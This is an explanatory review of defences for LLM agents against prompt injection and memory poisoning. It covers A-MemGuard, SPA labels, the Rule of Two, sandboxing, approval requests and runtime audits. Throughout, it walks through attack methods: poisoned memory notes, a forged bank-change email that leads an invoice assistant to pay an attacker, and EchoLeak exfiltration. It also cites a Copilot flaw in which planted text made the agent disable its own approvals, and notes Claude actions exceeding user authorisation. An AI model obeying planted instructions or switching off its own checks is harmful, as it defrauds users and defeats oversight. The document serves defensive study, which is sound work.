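A poisoned note can look harmless on its own. Wei and colleagues give the example of a note advising the agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which is reasonable until a phishing email arrives. They cite a test in which model-based detectors missed 66 per cent of poisoned entries. Their defence, A-MemGuard, compares the conclusions that different notes lead to:

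1. The agent retrieves several notes relevant to the user's request.
2. For each note, the model separately writes out how the note bears on the request and reduces this to a short chain of reasoning.
3. A-MemGuard scores how far each chain departs from the others and discards the notes behind the outliers.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons". If the agent's plan later resembles one of them, the agent has to reconsider.

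Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success rates by more than 95 per cent in their main tests and by more than 60 per cent for attacks that entered through ordinary use. The method assumes that most retrieved notes are sound. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), it fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other, because the forgeries then become the consensus.

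*MAFIA* (2026) later tested A-MemGuard's published code on medical-record tasks, retrieving four notes for each query, and found a high rate of false alarms. A-MemGuard flagged 72 to 81 per cent of the poisoned notes, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the harmless ones. If each harmless note had an independent 45 per cent chance of being flagged, A-MemGuard would let all four through only about 9 per cent of the time. The model also has to reason about each note separately, so, as *MEMSAD* (2026) points out, each query needs more computation as the agent retrieves more notes.

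### Expiry and rollback

Expiry dates limit how long a false note can do harm, but they also delete useful knowledge, and an agent can renew a note by rewriting it. Suppose a poisoned note lasts $T$ weeks, the agent retrieves it $r$ times a week, and each retrieval has a probability $p$ of producing a new poisoned note. Each poisoned note produces $rpT$ copies on average. With one retrieval a week, an eight-week limit and a 20 per cent chance of copying, that is 1.6 copies, so poisoned notes would tend to multiply faster than they expired. The runtime can prevent this by giving each new note the expiry date of its oldest source.

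Rollback means restoring the memory to an earlier state. If a company discovers in June that a note from March is false, restoring the March version would also erase three months of genuine notes. Deleting only the original may leave copies behind. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, between 37 and 63 per cent of poisoned retrievals included a note written later. A record of which notes influenced which, like the one in MemLineage, would let the company find and delete the copies too, though neither rollback nor deletion can recover a payment the agent has already made. MemLineage also logs every deletion, so nobody can quietly remove the evidence.

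### SPA: keeping labels from one request to the next

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang that checks the labels in a complete plan before running it, also keeps those labels between requests. Suppose a user asks it on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay that invoice:

1. On Monday, the planning model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. For each result, it also writes a short description of what the result will be, such as the details of the supplier's invoice.
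2. The runtime carries out the plan and stores three things separately: the invoice details, their labels and the description. The model wrote the description before anyone opened the invoice, so the attacker's text cannot be in it.
3. On Tuesday, the planning model sees the descriptions but not the stored details. It recognises the invoice from its description and writes a plan to retrieve it and pay.
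4. Before running the plan, the runtime restores Monday's labels. The account number is untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted data, so the runtime rejects the plan.

The model gets no second attempt at the plan, because a series of rejections could guide it towards an unsafe plan that passes.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into series of two to five requests and ran them with GPT-5.4 nano. They placed the attacks in the simulated data at the start of each series.

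| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values reduced performance only slightly. When an earlier request had stored the required result, the planner found it from its description 95 per cent of the time without label checks and 90 per cent with them. The label checks reduced performance much more, as they did with single requests.

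The security results are less informative. Attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks, and at least two of the successes recorded with the checks on were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks, which were planted instructions, barely test delayed memory poisoning. The experiment therefore gives a good idea of the labels' drawbacks but little indication of how many false account numbers they would stop.

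### A false account number, from March to June

Suppose the invoice assistant has a long-term memory without labels, and the attacker is patient:

1. In March, the attacker emails the company in the supplier's name. Among other news, the email mentions that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number.
2. A user asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail. The summary includes the new number, and at the end of the session the runtime saves a note that the supplier changed banks in March.
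3. In June, the attacker sends a forged invoice with the same number, and a user asks the assistant to pay it.
4. The number on the invoice differs from the one in the company's records. Normally the assistant would stop here. But the March note offers an explanation, that the records are out of date, so the assistant pays the attacker.

Several checks are possible in June, just before the payment:

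| Check in June | What it finds |
|---|---|
| A filter reads the note | Nothing, because the note is a plain statement with no instruction |
| The runtime verifies the note's signature or hash | Nothing, because the agent wrote the note and nobody has changed it |
| A-MemGuard compares the note with others | Possibly a conflict with older notes, but a genuine change of bank would cause the same conflict |
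| Software compares the invoice with the company's records | A mismatch, provided nobody has updated the records from the note |
| The runtime reads a label saved in March | That the number came from an outside email, so the user must confirm it |

The comparison with the company's records works only if ordinary software enforces it, since the model may accept the note's explanation for the mismatch. It also fails if the records are no longer independent of the note. Suppose that in April a colleague asks the assistant to update the supplier records, and it copies the new number from its note. In June the invoice, the note and the records all show the same number, which came from the attacker. A label copied from the note to the records along with the number would reveal the number's origin.

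Without labels, the company needs a source that the March email could not have influenced, such as the bank's payment history, which shows that every earlier payment to this supplier went to a different account. If the note includes a reference to the original email, the runtime can also look up the sender's address in the mail service's data. This may reveal that a stranger sent the email, but it would not detect someone using the supplier's real mailbox.

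These checks can show that the number is new or came from outside, but someone still has to confirm the change with the supplier, using a phone number the company had before March.

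## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted content

Some defences assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit the harm it can do. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). If that is right, a company that uses an agent has to decide what the agent could do at worst, and enforce limits that still hold when an attacker has fooled the model.

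### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses the untrusted content to tell the agent to find the private data and send it out, so removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

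Almost anything that makes a web request can send data out, including loading an image or showing the user a link. Microsoft's Copilot had all three capabilities in the EchoLeak attack, although it only answered questions. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the channel that sends data out. But users who combine MCP tools from different sources can bring all three capabilities together themselves, and no single vendor can prevent that.

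Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work alone. It needs a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta gives examples of how to remove each property:

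| Property removed | Email assistant | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent filters its data by author |
| B | Works in a test environment without private data | A research agent uses a browser with no logged-in accounts |
| C | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | A travel agent asks before each booking |

### Harm without a leak

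An email that makes an agent delete a folder or pay a stranger can do harm without revealing any data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta misses such attacks and welcomes Meta's addition of the ability to change state. But in a later update to the article, he objects that untrusted input combined with this ability can do harm even without private data.

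How much the rule misses depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If a company's live database counts, an agent that reads web pages and can delete the database has all three properties. Meta's research agent has only A and C, but it can fill in forms on any website, so an attacker could use it to post spam. Meta says the rule targets the most serious consequences and does not replace other safeguards.

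*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) treats leaks and unwanted actions as separate failures. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent fails the first test if it leaks anything the reference would not. It fails the second, called relative integrity, if outside text can make it act in a way that no outside text could make the reference act.

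In Dongol's model of an AgentDojo banking task, a planted instruction to make a second payment passes the leak test but fails the integrity test. EchoLeak fails the leak test because the address of an image in Copilot's answer contained stolen data. It passes the integrity test because Copilot's answers could already include images, so loading one was not a new kind of action.

Relative integrity does not rule out every false payment. If an invoice tells the agent to change the payee to an attacker, Dongol accepts the resulting payment, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice simply named the attacker. A company therefore needs to check the payee separately.

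### Changing permissions during a session

Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. For example, an agent can read untrusted web pages while it is able to communicate with the outside, then permanently lose that ability before it opens internal systems.

The loss has to be permanent because the context keeps what the agent has read. Suppose the agent reads a hostile page, goes offline, reads the company's accounts, and then loses access to the accounts and goes back online. It never had all three permissions at once, but its context now contains both the hostile text and the accounts, and it can send the accounts out. The runtime therefore has to track what the context contains as well as what the agent may currently do. Restarting with an empty context solves this, unless the agent carries over its notes.

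*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a runtime that automatically reduces an agent's permissions when the agent reads untrusted content. The runtime marks the model's state as contaminated. The agent can still summarise, classify and extract information, but the runtime denies high-risk actions or asks for approval. Only a fresh context or a procedure outside the model restores the permissions. This approach is simpler than tracking the provenance of each value, but it restricts the agent more.

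Dongol used computer-checked proofs to analyse several such controls on small model agents, assuming the worst case, in which the language model obeys planted instructions.

| Control | Prevents leaks | Prevents unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove risky tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Remove them some steps later | No | No |
| Return them while the old text is still in the context | No | No |
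| Allow requests to only one fixed web address | Yes | No |
| Have the user approve the next use of a tool | No | No |
| Have the user approve one exact call | Yes | Yes |

The last result assumes that the model eventually stops obeying planted instructions. Approving a tool's next use fails because the agent can use up the approval by following a planted instruction before it makes the call the user intended.

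The first control is secure, but it would stop the invoice assistant from doing its job, because the assistant could not make a payment after opening the attachment, which is untrusted content. A list of approved payees is less restrictive. It blocks transfers to unlisted accounts, but an attacker can still make the assistant pay a listed supplier twice.

### Tasks that need all three properties

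An invoice assistant needs to read strangers' emails, use company records and move money. A company could split the work so that one agent reads invoices and fills in a form, and a separate program makes payments from the form. This would keep instructions planted in an email from reaching the payment program, but a false account number could still pass through the form.

For such tasks, the Rule of Two requires a check but does not specify what the company should check. Meta concedes that the rule fits some valuable uses badly, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, which would rule out many useful assistants.

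### Isolated execution and outgoing connections

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network connections a program can use. The invoice assistant could convert each attachment in a sandbox that contains only that file and has no network access. A malicious attachment might then produce a false invoice, but it could not read the company's other files.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that the software running an agent does not automatically provide this isolation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

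The agent must also be unable to change its own restrictions. Dongol analyses a flaw in GitHub Copilot, which needed approval to run commands but not to edit project files. One of those files contained a setting that turned off the approvals, so an instruction in a code comment could make Copilot change the setting and then run a command without approval. Visual Studio Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, now asks the user before the agent edits the editor's settings files.

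Limits on outgoing connections restrict where data can go, but a list of approved domains did not stop EchoLeak. Meta suggests a stricter rule for its travel agent, which may open only addresses that trusted sources return, because an address the agent constructs itself could contain stolen data.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company's Safe Url system is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

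### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

In the same account, published in March 2026, OpenAI says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, about a company restructuring. The email listed ordinary tasks and, among them, claimed that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in 50 per cent of tests with one user request, for thorough research into the day's emails.

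OpenAI says filters usually miss such well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so separate software caps refunds and flags likely phishing. OpenAI therefore advises designers to ask what controls would be placed on a human in the same job, and to build those for the agent.

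The corresponding technique in security engineering is source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An attack needs both, so a designer can let the agent read email and put the controls on following links. OpenAI says the model's training stops most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT, but it gives no figures for that claim or for Safe Url.

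When OpenAI made a similar comparison in December 2025, The Decoder called it misleading. One important difference is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a lie that deceives one human worker may not deceive the next. If a company caps refunds at $50 per customer, an attacker who sends the same text from 10,000 customer accounts could take $500,000. An agent therefore needs limits on its total activity as well as on each action, and those limits may have to be tighter than a human worker's.

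### A payment service that checks the payee itself

OpenAI's guide for companies recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and having the affected system check authorisation separately. For the invoice assistant, the bank service can check the payee itself, whatever the agent believes. Suppose a forged invoice has convinced the assistant that a supplier, Acme, has a new account:

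1. The assistant asks the service to pay Acme $4,800 and supplies the attacker's account number.
2. The service looks up Acme in its own list of verified suppliers. The assistant can't edit this list, and the service ignores any explanation the assistant gives.
3. The account numbers differ, so the service refuses the payment and alerts a member of staff.
4. If the numbers had matched, the service would also have checked that the amount agreed with an unpaid purchase order and was below the limit for automatic payments.

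The service could also accept only a supplier's name and an order number, so that the assistant cannot supply a wrong account number. Requiring the order to be unpaid stops an attacker from making the assistant pay a listed supplier twice for it.

These checks still depend on the company's rules. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The rules may allow both the supplier and the amount, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A rule requiring an existing order for every payment would catch this.

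The service should run its checks in ordinary code. Dongol uses records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts by telling a language model to admit only people who enter a secret code. One 18-character phrase that contained none of the codes opened 43 accounts. A program that compared the phrase with each code would have refused it every time. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't show how often the phrase works.

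### What an approval request has to show

When fixed rules can't determine whether to allow an action, a person can decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask for approval before every action and others that ask only when an action would leave the sandbox. Some also let the user edit the action before approving it.

OpenAI says reviewers need to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user wanted, tying the approval to the exact action, showing the combined consequence of the steps, and making every claim checkable. For the forged invoice, a useful request might read:

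> Pay Acme $4,800 for order 1182?
> Account on this invoice: ending 4471 (from an email attachment).
> Account used for all earlier payments: ending 0925.

As with agent data injection, the runtime has to take these details from its own records, not from the model.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that runs a command, reports its effects to an approver, and keeps the result only if the approver allows it. The approver is a language model, but a person could use the same report. The method suits changes to files better than bank transfers, which may be impossible to reverse.

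### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe. Users may reject more plans because they read them more carefully, or because plans give them more to disagree with.

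An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides more direct evidence. During a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and fatigue reduced that to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default in place of these requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

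The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 such actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in an email cannot reach it directly. But without the tool results, it can't be used to check where a value came from. A transfer to a forged account number could look the same as a transfer to the right one, which is another reason for the payment service to check the payee. If that service also handles routine payments, staff have to review only the exceptions.

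### Flaws in the runtime's own code

Most of these controls depend on the runtime, which can have bugs. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested flaws that attackers could exploit through add-on skills. In eight agents with configurable approvals, 31 of the 89 flaws that the approvals should have covered remained exploitable. Sometimes the agent's code never checked the approval policy, and sometimes the policy left out the operation.

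*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of the code that runs agents on users' own computers. The researchers examined only OpenClaw and mentioned another agent, Nanobot, as an example without testing it. OpenClaw's project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and the researchers could recover usable code from before the fix for 446 of them.

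Of these 446 flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common type, with 77 cases, let someone bypass authorisation. Another 31 let a program reach files outside its permitted folder, 30 let an attacker inject commands, and 20 could make the agent send requests to addresses it should not contact. The project's maintainers had already disclosed all of them, so the total partly reflects how closely people had examined OpenClaw.

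Some of the flaws undermine the controls directly. For example, the name of a project folder could enter the system prompt unsanitized, so an attacker who chose the name could write text that the model would treat as the developer's. The researchers also point out that every part of such a runtime has the user's full privileges, so a fault in one part can expose everything the user can reach.

To find similar flaws automatically, they built ClawAudit, a set of rules for two existing code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They first mapped the points where untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, such as building a prompt, running a command or opening a connection. They then wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries based on the 229 flaws disclosed before April, and tested them on the 217 disclosed later:

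| Scanner | Later flaws detected with standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The test was generous because it counted a flaw as detected if any warning appeared in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, even if the warning concerned something else. On the full OpenClaw code of June 2026, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three in each sample correct, or 12 per cent. A correct warning meant only that the code matched the risky pattern, not that an attacker could exploit it.

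ClawAudit is therefore more useful for directing an expert's attention than for certifying that a runtime is safe. It also works poorly when a flaw depends on what the developers intended, such as a command missing from a list of forbidden ones. Claude Code's exemption for the ping command was a flaw of this kind.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) distinguishes controls that act when an agent issues a command from controls in the system the command would change. It proposes recording a person's decision and enforcing it just before the change takes effect. A payment service on a separate computer, with its own supplier list and approval records, would still reject the forged account number even if an attacker took over the assistant's runtime. The service can have bugs too, but it is much smaller than an agent's runtime and doesn't need to interpret emails.
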